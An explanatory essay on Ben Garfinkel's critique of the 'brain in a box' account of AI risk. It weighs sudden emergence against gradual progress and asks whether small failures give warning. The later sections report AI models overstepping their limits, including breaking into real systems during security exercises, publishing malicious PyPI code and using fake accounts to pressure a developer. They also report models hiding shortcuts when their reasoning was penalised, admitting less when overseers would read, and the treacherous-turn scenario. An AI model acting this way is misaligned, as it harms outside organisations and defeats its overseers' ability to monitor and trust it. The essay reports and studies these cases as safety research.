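# Ben Garfinkel's critique of the "AGI" and "brain in a box" framing of AI risk

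## The "brain in a box" picture and Garfinkel's alternatives

Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence. Between 2018 and 2020 he re-examined the best-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had developed this argument in essays from the 2000s onwards, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out most fully in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Garfinkel came to think that the argument assumes a particular scenario, in which AI matters fairly little until a single machine with the abilities of a human mind appears more or less overnight. He calls this the "brain in a box" scenario, and he thinks something more gradual is much more likely.

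*Superintelligence* first drew Garfinkel into the field, and he initially found its argument convincing. He studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale, then worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he was a research fellow when he made the critique. He is now Executive Director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), according to his profile on its website. GovAI was once part of the Future of Humanity Institute and is now a separate non-profit.

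Garfinkel's critique is spread across several texts. It began with *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and had begun to move into AI careers. Garfinkel told them that the published arguments about AI risk were not decisive. The fullest public version of the critique is *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long podcast interview with Howie Lempel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published in July 2020. Garfinkel then gave written answers to readers' questions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. There he pointed to two slide decks that condense his views, "Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence" and "Unpacking Classic Arguments for AI Risk", and to a longer draft on the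 idea of a fast takeoff, *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020).

Newer arguments for worrying about AI existed by then, and Garfinkel had some sympathy with them. He critiqued the older ones because they had brought the most people into the field and had been worked out in far more detail. Bostrom devotes over a hundred pages of his book to them, while a newer argument might have a couple of blog posts.

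### The classic argument and its unargued first step

As Garfinkel summarised it for Lempel and colleagues, the classic argument starts with developers building a system about as clever as a person. The argument holds that a much cleverer one follows very soon, because a program can be improved in ways a human can't. Its owners can run it on far more computing power so that it thinks faster, or let it rewrite its own code, and each gain in intelligence makes it better at the AI research that produces the next gain. The result is a superintelligence, far more capable than any person or any other machine. It will presumably pursue some goal, and most goals a developer might give it differ subtly from what the developer would have asked for after thinking through all the consequences. The difference hardly matters in a weak machine, but a superintelligence would pursue its goal to the end, even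 where that goal departs from what the developer would have wanted.

In the standard example, a factory owner tells such a system to maximise paperclip production. The system works out that money, political power and raw materials can all be used to make more paperclips, and that people who notice what it is doing will try to switch it off. So it seizes the resources and disables the people. The example is meant to show how an innocent instruction could become lethal when a sufficiently competent agent carries it out, not to forecast what will happen.

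Garfinkel's first objection concerns the start of the argument, the state of the world when the human-level system appears, whereas most disputes concern the later intelligence explosion or the system's goals. In the brain-in-a-box scenario, earlier AI consists of narrow systems, such as self-driving cars and programs that read medical images, whose combined effect on the world is not very large. Then, over a day or perhaps a month, a single system appears that is roughly as good as a person at most mental tasks, and not much better or worse at any of them. Garfinkel describes it as "almost like a human brain sitting on a computer somewhere". The scenario assumes both that nothing of consequence comes before this system and that its strengths and weaknesses match a person's.

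The phrase "brain in a box" comes from Yudkowsky, who used it in a June 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion, which Hanson (2011) recorded in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, was that whoever moved first in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky spoke of a "brain in a box in a basement" and said he stole the phrase because he loved it. He pictured a programming team much like those already trying to build general AI. The team finds some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and after a while in its basement produces an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, which leads to the intelligence explosion.

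Yudkowsky's basement scenario therefore includes both the arrival of the capable system and its explosive improvement. Garfinkel uses the shortened phrase "brain in a box" mainly for the arrival, and his draft gives the two events different names. Sudden emergence is the claim that the first human-level system appears abruptly, after a run of mostly inconsequential ones. Explosive aftermath is the claim that AI then improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence*, an entry in an online wiki, credits Garfinkel with coining the term and defines it as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can. According to the wiki, the field needed the distinction because people say "hard takeoff" for either event, and it is often unclear which they mean.

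Each claim could be true without the other. A human-level system might appear suddenly and then improve slowly because further progress required more chips or experiments. Or AI might spread through the economy over decades and still reach a point after which change speeds up. Garfinkel takes the second possibility seriously because research might go much faster once it no longer depends on a limited supply of human researchers.

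*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's statement of the "brain in a box" view, in which a "fast" rise in capability means weeks or hours and the resulting system is vastly smarter than anything around it. Writers on AI risk had argued at length about what would happen after such a system appeared, but had written much less about whether AI would emerge this way. Speaking from memory, Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he did not think anything in *Superintelligence* directly compares the brain in a box with a more gradual path, or argues for expecting it. Elsewhere he knew of a few paragraphs in scattered white papers and parts of a 2008 blog exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He had mostly picked up the case for it in conversation.

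This objection matters because a good part of the rest of the argument depends on sudden emergence. Lempel suggested that the explosive feedback might begin when one AI system has more power to improve AI than all the others combined. Garfinkel answered that for such a system to exist, some large jump must already have happened. If many systems are already doing parts of the research, a new human-level system joins a process that is well under way, and it is much less obvious why it would pull far ahead of the others. In his written answers, Garfinkel called sudden emergence "one of the biggest cruxes", meaning a question whose answer ought to change how worried people are. He put the probability of a jump of the classic kind below 10%, a number he described as somewhat made up.

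### Smooth expansion, specialised systems and something messier

In Garfinkel's main alternative, smooth expansion, AI continues to progress much as it already was when he spoke. Each year machines can do some tasks that they could not do the year before, such as beating the best human chess player or outperforming a typical person at recognising certain kinds of image. Individual systems also become more general, meaning that a single system can do a wider range of things. On this view, generality is a matter of degree, as are how far ahead a system plans and how independently it acts.

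Lempel asked whether human-level AI would follow at once if AI became good at science, and at programming AI in particular. This is where such a curve seems most likely to break. Garfinkel replied that "do science" is not a single task. Producing a new chip at Intel or Nvidia, for example, takes many kinds of mental work, including designing the chip, planning the factory and deciding where to get materials. Under smooth expansion, machines take over a growing share of these tasks, and there is no single year in which science goes from unautomated to automated. He allowed that someone who already expects a sudden leap in the number of tasks AI can do could expect one here too. That seems right, since he describes how progress could be gradual even within AI research but gives no independent reason to think it will be.

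Very general systems may also never become important. Garfinkel took this idea from his colleague Eric Drexler, whose report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues, as Garfinkel understood it, that people overestimate the part such systems will play. Most AI at the time was specialised, which gave some reason to expect that it would stay that way. It was also easier to build two systems that each did one job well than one system that did both. For example, researchers could more easily train a program to play a single Atari game than to play them all. Drexler saw a wider pattern in which cells become more specialised in larger organisms and workers become more specialised in more complex economies, so an economy run largely by AI might favour specialists too. Developers who care about safety also have a reason to keep their systems narrow, since the classic fears are about very general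 systems causing havoc.

The parts of this case based on the AI of 2019 have held up worst, because general-purpose language models soon became the centre of the field. The economic part is harder to dismiss, though a reader named Elliot challenged it in the written discussion. Elliot argued that somebody has to decide how to use all the narrow tools, and that replacing this person with a faster and more intelligent machine would make the whole system more effective. Garfinkel thought it plausible that general systems would be especially useful for managing other systems, but he wasn't sure. He could imagine an AI that was very good at allocating computing power among training runs and could do little else.

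He did not settle on either picture. The possibility he considered "maybe even most likely" was an odd mixture, gradual in some way, with systems at many levels of generality and independence, and very hard to describe in advance. This position is honest, but a forecast this loose is difficult to prove wrong. It does exclude the scenario in which a brain in a box appears in a world without other advanced AI.

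Lempel asked what the world might look like by the time human-level AI arrived, and whether to imagine something like self-driving cars in every industry. Garfinkel thought that was a reasonable start. One could take a government list of the tasks people are paid for and cross off many of them. But he warned that this exercise would mislead, and he drew a comparison with farming. A huge share of human labour once went into farming, and someone trying to foresee mechanisation might have pictured the same economy with tractors in place of field hands. Instead, people moved into new kinds of work, and industrial technology also produced railways and tanks, which did not replace anyone's farm work. Computers likewise brought social media. AI could already generate convincing fake video, which no unaided human brain can do. On this view, a world close to human-level AI would have many capabilities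 that do not match any task people had been paid to do.

### The trouble with AGI as a threshold

If progress is smooth, "the arrival of AGI" is an odd milestone, because machines improve at different tasks at different rates. A system counts as AGI only when it can do everything a person can, so the date depends on whichever ability comes last. By then, the system may have been far better than people at most other tasks for years. Many other systems would also exist, including earlier ones that had already transformed parts of the world and were superintelligent in some respect. Classic accounts start from a machine equal to a person at every task, but such a machine might never exist.

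Garfinkel wrote in his answers that if progress is relatively smooth, there is no clean division between narrow and general systems, and the line between having AGI and not having it is blurry or somewhat arbitrary. He had a similar worry about "transformative AI", a term forecasters use for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wrote that even with a video recording of the future, he might have a lot of trouble saying in which decade transformative AI had arrived.

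Even if the threshold for AGI is blurred, it could still matter if crossing it slightly ahead of everyone else brought a decisive advantage. Elliot also raised this point, saying that even in a fairly gradual world one group might build AGI some months before the next, and a few months might be enough. Garfinkel answered that the smoother progress is, the harder it is to see how one group could get far ahead, and that he expected machines to take over the management of other AI systems bit by bit. But he admitted that he did not know how uneven progress would have to be before such a lead became plausible. His doubt about the threshold is therefore only as strong as his case for smooth progress, since the date of AGI might be quite easy to name if it emerged suddenly.

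### What Garfinkel does not dispute

Garfinkel rejects the common reply to the paperclip story that a machine so clever would know better. He accepts what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can in principle go together with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system could care only about paperclips. He also accepts the instrumental convergence thesis, that a wide range of goals would give a system reason to seek the same things, such as resources and protection against being switched off. But he objects that people treated these theses as nearly enough to establish a high risk. He pointed out that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, though we can't infer from this how engineers will build one. Similarly, we can't infer which goals engineers will actually produce from the fact that most possible goals are dangerous.

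Garfinkel distinguished sudden emergence from the two theses, which he considered true but insufficient. He said that the premise of a sudden, localised leap in AI progress would be mistaken if such a leap is unlikely.

Garfinkel also did not think that having many AI systems would make the world safe. If most of them were badly misaligned, meaning that they pursued things their makers did not intend, he would not count on them to keep one another in check, just as endangered gorillas should not count on warring human communities to do so. He did not claim much originality for his critique. When the writer Wei Dai objected that others had noticed problems with the classic arguments long before, Garfinkel agreed and named Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace, who had published good critiques more than a decade earlier. In the 2018 talk, he had told his audience to take his more technical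 doubts with a grain of salt because he was not a technical researcher.

In the same talk, he said that AI safety and governance stood "head and shoulders" above most other areas to work in. He said that fewer than a hundred people in the world were then working on either from a very long-term perspective, which he found surprisingly few. Two years later, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at between 0.1% and 1%, and considered that more than high enough to justify a lot of work.

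## Would human-level AI arrive suddenly? Arguments, history and measured progress

Garfinkel gave separate odds for two events that the classic story combines. He put the chance of a very large jump to human-level AI below 10%. He thought it at least one-third likely that the pace of change in the world would eventually become radically faster, but gave less than a 5% chance that such a shift would take two years or less. His marker for the shift, borrowed from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was a year in which the economy grows by 50%.

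The arguments on both sides have developed since, and there is now a good deal more to measure.

### Three arguments for a jump

Garfinkel listed three reasons to expect human-level AI to emerge suddenly: human intelligence evolved in a way that might suggest it, AI might lack just one crucial insight, and AI might have to pass a threshold of computing power. None of them persuaded him that a jump was likely. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reviewed versions of the same arguments in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). It also found them weak but considered the question open.

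The argument from evolution is that humans are vastly more successful than chimpanzees, their close relatives, so a small change in brains seems to have made an enormous difference. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 comment that this "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. But natural selection favoured animals that did well physically and socially in the short term, not science or engineering as such, and AI Impacts doubts that early humans did much better in those ways than their relatives. Someone breeding apes for technological ability from the start might have got a chimp-sized brain that did a somewhat worse version of what humans do. AI developers are more like that breeder, so they should expect to pass through the intermediate stages. It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual brainpower, since language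 lets people build on one another's inventions.

The second argument is that intelligence rests on one fairly simple idea, and that whoever finds it will jump ahead. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. Expecting one from AI would require some reason to think that intelligence is simpler than almost every other invention, and some evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

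The third argument has a similar weakness. If more computing power brings disproportionate gains in ability, as a somewhat larger brain may have done for humans, developers would have every reason to buy a lot of it early. They would then already be using huge amounts by the time they neared human level. A jump would require the opportunity for such gains to appear suddenly. People sometimes add that software is easily copied, which would make an existing jump bigger, but it's hard to see how it could cause one. One human-level system could become millions within days, but any program can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to every computer at once, and nothing dramatic follows because it replaces one that was only slightly worse.

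*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a general reason to expect gradual progress, which underlies these replies. If you can do something well in a year, you can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Most technologies combine many small innovations and work tolerably without some of them. The essay allows two exceptions: fields that few people work on, such as powered flight before the Wright brothers, and technologies that do nothing until every part is in place, such as nuclear bombs, which need a self-sustaining chain reaction. Many people work on AI, so the case for sudden emergence seems to need the second exception.

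### Byrnes's new paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn like a brain, gives the fullest recent defence of the brain in a box in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm that will, and expects the world to be much like today's when that happens.

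His main evidence is the human brain. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about a hundred million similar units, whose design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design. Nobody yet knows how it works, so at least one powerful algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes estimates that a human-level system of this kind might need only about one consumer gaming chip, even for its training. He thinks getting from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligence might take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar years. At the low end, all of this progress could happen in a single training run. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario written by people who expect language models to reach superintelligence, in which the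 same progress takes millions of person-years.

Language models learn by imitating human text, which makes them useful early, but Byrnes thinks it also keeps them from going far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human player took a lot of work, and getting it far beyond that level took very little more. He argues that anything that could stop a brain-like system from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from doing impressive work, so most of the difficult work would be done by the time anyone noticed the system.

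This scenario depends almost entirely on sudden emergence. AI passes human level on the way from obscurity to superintelligence, and Byrnes says the rise would be very sharp even if the system never improved its own code. Self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the rise.

A reader commenting under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes the AlphaZero comparison, estimating that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. That increase would matter little if human-level AI runs on one gaming chip, as Byrnes estimates, because three hundred chips are easy to find. But if it needs a data centre, building three hundred of them would take years, and everyone would notice. Byrnes says he won't defend his low estimate of the computing requirement in this essay. Another commenter, under a second copy of the essay, complained that its controversial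 claims rest only on his intuition. A third suspected that human-level AI would be a language model with some extra parts attached, which would make its arrival much less abrupt.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier. But he points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers with a million-dollar prize, as an example of how a problem can stay unsolved despite a long effort. He expects language models to remain everyday productivity aids, like programming tools and search engines. If he underrates them, they could transform research before anyone finds the new algorithm, or help to find it. Either way, the brain in a box would appear in a world that already had other advanced AI. He replies that he isn't sure this matters, because he considers the world before the new algorithm the lesser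 problem.

### Would an explosion follow?

The claim that progress would be explosive after human-level AI arrives needs its own argument. The classic argument is that each machine will build a better one. This gives no reason to expect human-level AI to emerge suddenly, because the ability to speed up research can itself grow gradually, with systems that speed it up a little coming before systems that speed it up a lot. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Christiano, who expects AI that produces 50% economic growth to come before AI that produces 100% growth, probably by some years. He also says that researchers in the field roughly agree that progress will already be very fast by the time AI reaches human level. They disagree about how much the world will have changed before then.

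The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that an intelligence explosion would happen at all. He points out that the proposed growth is extreme. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Real quantities sometimes grow like this for a while and then level off. In a famous 1960 model, world population became infinite by 2026.

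Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed far more people and money to keep up the pace. The chip example also partly weakens his argument, since AI could supply research labour on a scale that no industry could hire, though it couldn't supply factories or the results of slow experiments as quickly. Garfinkel's odds, with a fair chance of radical acceleration and a small chance of getting there within two years, fit this mixed evidence quite well.

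### Jumps in past technologies

How often technologies jump is a recurring question in the theoretical arguments. Katja Grace, one of the early critics whom Garfinkel credited, studied it with colleagues at AI Impacts. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes their search through 38 trends (37 by another count in the same article), from the height of buildings to the price of books. The team extended each trend forward as a straight line or an exponential curve, then calculated how many years of ordinary progress each new advance equalled. Grace called a jump large if it represented more than a century of such progress, and robust if it fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

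Ten events passed both tests. The most dramatic was the invention of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Others include the first transatlantic telegraph, an enormous Victorian steamship and a superconductor that worked at a surprisingly high temperature. Five more events were each equivalent to between ten and a hundred years of progress, and another 48 departed from trends too unclear to say much about.

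About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That share is high partly because the team had picked many trends in which someone suspected a jump, and some trends covered thousands of years. The average rate was about one jump per trend per thousand years. It matters more for human-level AI that about 14% of all the progress in these trends came in large, robust jumps. If reaching human level is like reaching any other point on a trend, 14% is a crude estimate of the chance that a jump gets us there, and probably too high given how the team chose its cases. Garfinkel's "below 10%" looks reasonable in comparison.

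Jumps were most common in trends that tracked single features of products, such as the size of ships, and much rarer elsewhere. That is mildly reassuring, since many people are working directly on the overall ability of AI. The team found no substantial jump in chess or image recognition, but these were the only two AI trends it checked.

Some jumps also hide gradual progress. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown managed it in 1919, the record speed for the crossing went up about fourfold at once. Anyone following the progress of aeroplanes would have seen that jump coming. Being able to do everything a person can is a similar threshold, so AGI could arrive abruptly by that measure after years of visible progress.

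The two hypotheses are also more closely linked in the historical data than they are logically. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needs checking. If it is correct, a sudden emergence would make fast progress afterwards more likely.

A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* disputed that jumps are rare. The commenter looked at 50 technologies, which they considered a random enough sample, and found a rate of big jumps much higher than the 5% under discussion there. Their examples included the Bessemer process for making steel and the activated sludge method of treating sewage. But they marked another example, the printing press, as probably wrong, and Grace found no robust jump there either. The rate depends so much on which technologies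 one picks and what one measures about them that no single figure deserves much weight. The record does rule out the claims that technologies never jump and that important ones usually do.

### Measured AI progress

Some measurements of AI progress look a lot like a jump. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent. By early 2023, the best models could answer questions fluently, but they did little better than random guessing on science questions that need a lot of reasoning. Later models outscored experts with doctorates on such questions.

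This is very fast, but this kind of test exaggerates suddenness. Its designers look for questions that current systems fail, so scores start low, and a system may improve for some time before it can answer many of them. The Atlantic record showed the same pattern. But Byrnes pointed out in *Foom & Doom 1* that the AI of 2025 was nowhere near able to carry out large projects such as planning a company, founding it and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

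A system that outscored experts on hard questions but needed people to keep a large project on track was much closer to the lopsided machine Garfinkel expected than to a human brain on a computer. That counts against the brain in a box as a description of language models. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because he expects the jump to come without warning from a different kind of AI.

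Drexler's prediction of specialized AI systems has held up less well. The same general-purpose models now do mathematics, write software and take on office research, and developers adapt them to particular jobs instead of building a separate system for each. Several companies compete to build these models, as we would expect if progress were smooth, though public test scores can't show how far ahead an unreleased model might be.

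Test scores are little help in judging whether human-level AI would have an explosive aftermath, because that depends on how much each gain in AI speeds up the next. AI Impacts notes that such feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast and far enough to dominate the world. The group would find the argument from feedback loops stronger if models built on current data predicted very fast growth. Christiano's marker instead measures the effect of any such feedback on the economy as a whole.

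Growth is still less than a tenth of Christiano's marker of 50%. American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), and part of that growth was spending on the AI build-out. Output per hour was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its recent range (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

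The modest growth is some evidence against an explosion, which supports Garfinkel, but it counts against him on sudden emergence. Smooth expansion implies that AI will have changed the economy a great deal before human-level systems arrive, whereas Byrnes expects life to look fairly ordinary until they do. If human-level AI is decades away, the economic effects have plenty of time to build up, but if it is a few years away, they are already smaller than smooth expansion would predict.

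Garfinkel remarked that if human labour became irrelevant within ten years, this would itself imply a jump. Forethought sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Anyone who expects such AI to replace nearly all human work that soon can't also expect progress to be smooth in Garfinkel's sense. But the jump would be in the pace of economic change, and many systems from competing companies could cause it together, without a brain in a box.

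## Do small failures give warning? Laboratory tests and real incidents

Garfinkel finds gradual progress reassuring mainly because he thinks dangerous problems should show up in weak systems before strong ones. If a training method tends to produce badly behaved AI, the first such systems won't be able to do much damage. People will notice the problem, and developers can test one fix after another. They can also use existing AI tools to check the next system. Researchers call a failure a "warning shot" when it falls short of catastrophe but reveals a safety problem while there is still time to act.

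In his written answers, Garfinkel named two main benefits of smooth progress. Smaller mishaps make people aware of the risks, and people can learn by trial and error. He did not count the spread of power among many AI systems as a major benefit, since most of them would still have to be safe. So if smaller mishaps don't give warning, or nobody acts on the warning, gradual progress protects us much less than it seems to.

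Garfinkel contrasted this with the brain in a box scenario, where one training run matters and the system might look harmless at the start and take over the world by the end. Under smooth progress, developers would carry out countless training runs over several years, producing systems of middling ability for many kinds of work. An accidental catastrophe would require people to miss the faults in their methods throughout those years.

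### A system that waits

The standard objection is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. A system that has unwanted goals and understands its situation has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It acts on its goals only once nobody can stop it, so its earlier good behaviour is no evidence of good goals. Elliot, the reader who questioned Garfinkel about AGI as a threshold, raised a version of this objection, saying that a system might seem aligned throughout its training and reveal the flaw only when it had become extremely powerful. Elliot added that no training environment can reproduce the position of being the most powerful agent on Earth.

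Garfinkel replied that if training methods tended to produce deceptive systems, he would expect people to see "failed or non-catastrophic acts of deception" first. Deceiving people well is hard, and a system that is only fairly good at it should sometimes get caught.

This reply is attractive because even deception that usually works is likely to be caught at some point if it is tried often enough. Suppose each attempt has a 90% chance of escaping notice. If there are 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them escape notice is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. On average, people would catch five of the 50.

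The weak point is the assumption that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model tend to behave the same way and often face the same checks, so whatever gets past a check once will probably get past it again. Suppose the 50 attempts come from five models, and each model's ten attempts are either all caught or all missed. The chance that all 50 escape notice is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If all 50 are caught or missed together, the chance is 90%, the same as for a single attempt.

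A system might also attempt deception only when it is very likely to get away with it. If its chance of success is 99.9% each time, 50 independent attempts will all succeed about 95% of the time. But it would have to judge those chances correctly, and a moderately capable system will presumably get some of them wrong. Garfinkel's reply therefore depends on there being a period in which systems are capable enough to try deceiving people but not capable enough to know when it will work. Smooth progress makes such a period likely, but it could be short, and people might not be looking in the right place.

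### Shortcuts, seen and unseen

In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel's own example of an early, harmless deception was a simulated robot gripper that OpenAI trained in 2017 to grasp an object. The researchers had people watch pairs of short video clips and pick the better one, rather than writing a formula for success, and the system learned to do what people preferred. The gripper learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers spotted the trick and added lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

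This is close to an ideal warning shot, since the failure was visible, did no harm and was easy to fix. But it is weak evidence about the treacherous turn, because nothing suggests that the gripper planned to mislead anyone. Its training rewarded whatever looked good to the people watching.

A more recent case went less well. Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. In October 2026 Google described, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a training run in which it had accidentally applied to this written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the first figure alone would have overstated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model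 writes in its reasoning.

Trial and error can therefore remove the warnings it depends on. In both cases, the researchers were responding to a fault they could see. Adding lines to the picture gave people a better view of the gripper, but the penalty made the cheating harder to see. This happened without any sudden jump in ability.

### Break-ins during safety tests

By 2026 there were also real incidents to learn from. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examined four of them that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each case, Claude was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. Claude was told that the exercise had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

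The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model read that a user at its fictional target regularly installed a package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It decided to publish malicious code there under that name. To open an account, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a disposable email service that worked. Fifteen outside systems installed the code, all of them probably run by security companies that scan new software. One leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

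In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target. The model did this in four separate runs and attacked the same company each time, which is a small example of why one can't treat copies of a model as independent. An unreleased research model broke into one outside system and stopped when it realised its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, couldn't, and went on to attack outsiders' systems.

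Anthropic blamed two faults. The models pursued their tasks recklessly, and they reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. The four cases are therefore warnings about recklessness much more than about a treacherous turn. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, charts agent incidents on separate axes for how far the agent knowingly overstepped its bounds and how deceptive it was.

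A separate incident did involve deception. The UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts. This is roughly what Garfinkel predicted, a deception that people discovered before it led to anything catastrophic. But the model was deceiving an outsider to finish its task, whereas the treacherous turn concerns a system that deceives its own developers about its goals.

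### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic then used the records of the incidents to run experiments. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious code and changed the evidence it saw. Adding signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without them. It stopped publishing the code by the original route only when told outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

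Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

One experiment bears more directly on deception. The researchers paused the record at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be doing real harm. It acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect and warns that the wording of a question can change the answer. Still, the model admitted less when it expected its overseers to read the reply, which is what a weak, early form of concealment might look like.

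Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted limits. It counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the AI that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

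A simulation based on an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, tested whether minor cheating leads to serious misbehaviour. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat attacked it in 38% of runs. If that result holds more widely, minor cheating in training is a useful warning of serious misbehaviour later, and developers can look for such cheating long before a model is dangerous.

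Such tests can isolate causes, because researchers can change one line and rerun the same scene. They also show how often a behavior occurs, which a handful of incidents can't. But a model that calls a simulated network simulated is correct, so its harmful actions there may be weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. In the simulated exercise, the models did severe harm only after writing that something about the situation was fake. The PyPI incident happened on the real internet. Mythos 5 gave the same excuse there, but it was wrong, and other people's computers ran its code.

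The newer models' lower rates may mean that better training worked, or that the models became better at noticing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum. Bostrom had warned that people who see each smarter model behave better may wrongly conclude that smarter models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, however, the two newer models decided less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake. Even when they decided it was fake, they did severe harm less often. This favours the training explanation for this test, as far as a model's written reasoning can show what it has noticed.

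### Early failures, late discovery

Garfinkel's prediction that weak forms of a failure would precede strong ones held up well here. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of both faults before the break-ins. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' login details. Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure.

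People were much slower to notice. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the three other cases, which Anthropic had found by searching roughly 141,000 records. That search missed the January incident, which staff found while gathering records to share with METR.

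Anthropic misread the first three cases even after finding them. It initially called them closer to operational failures because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

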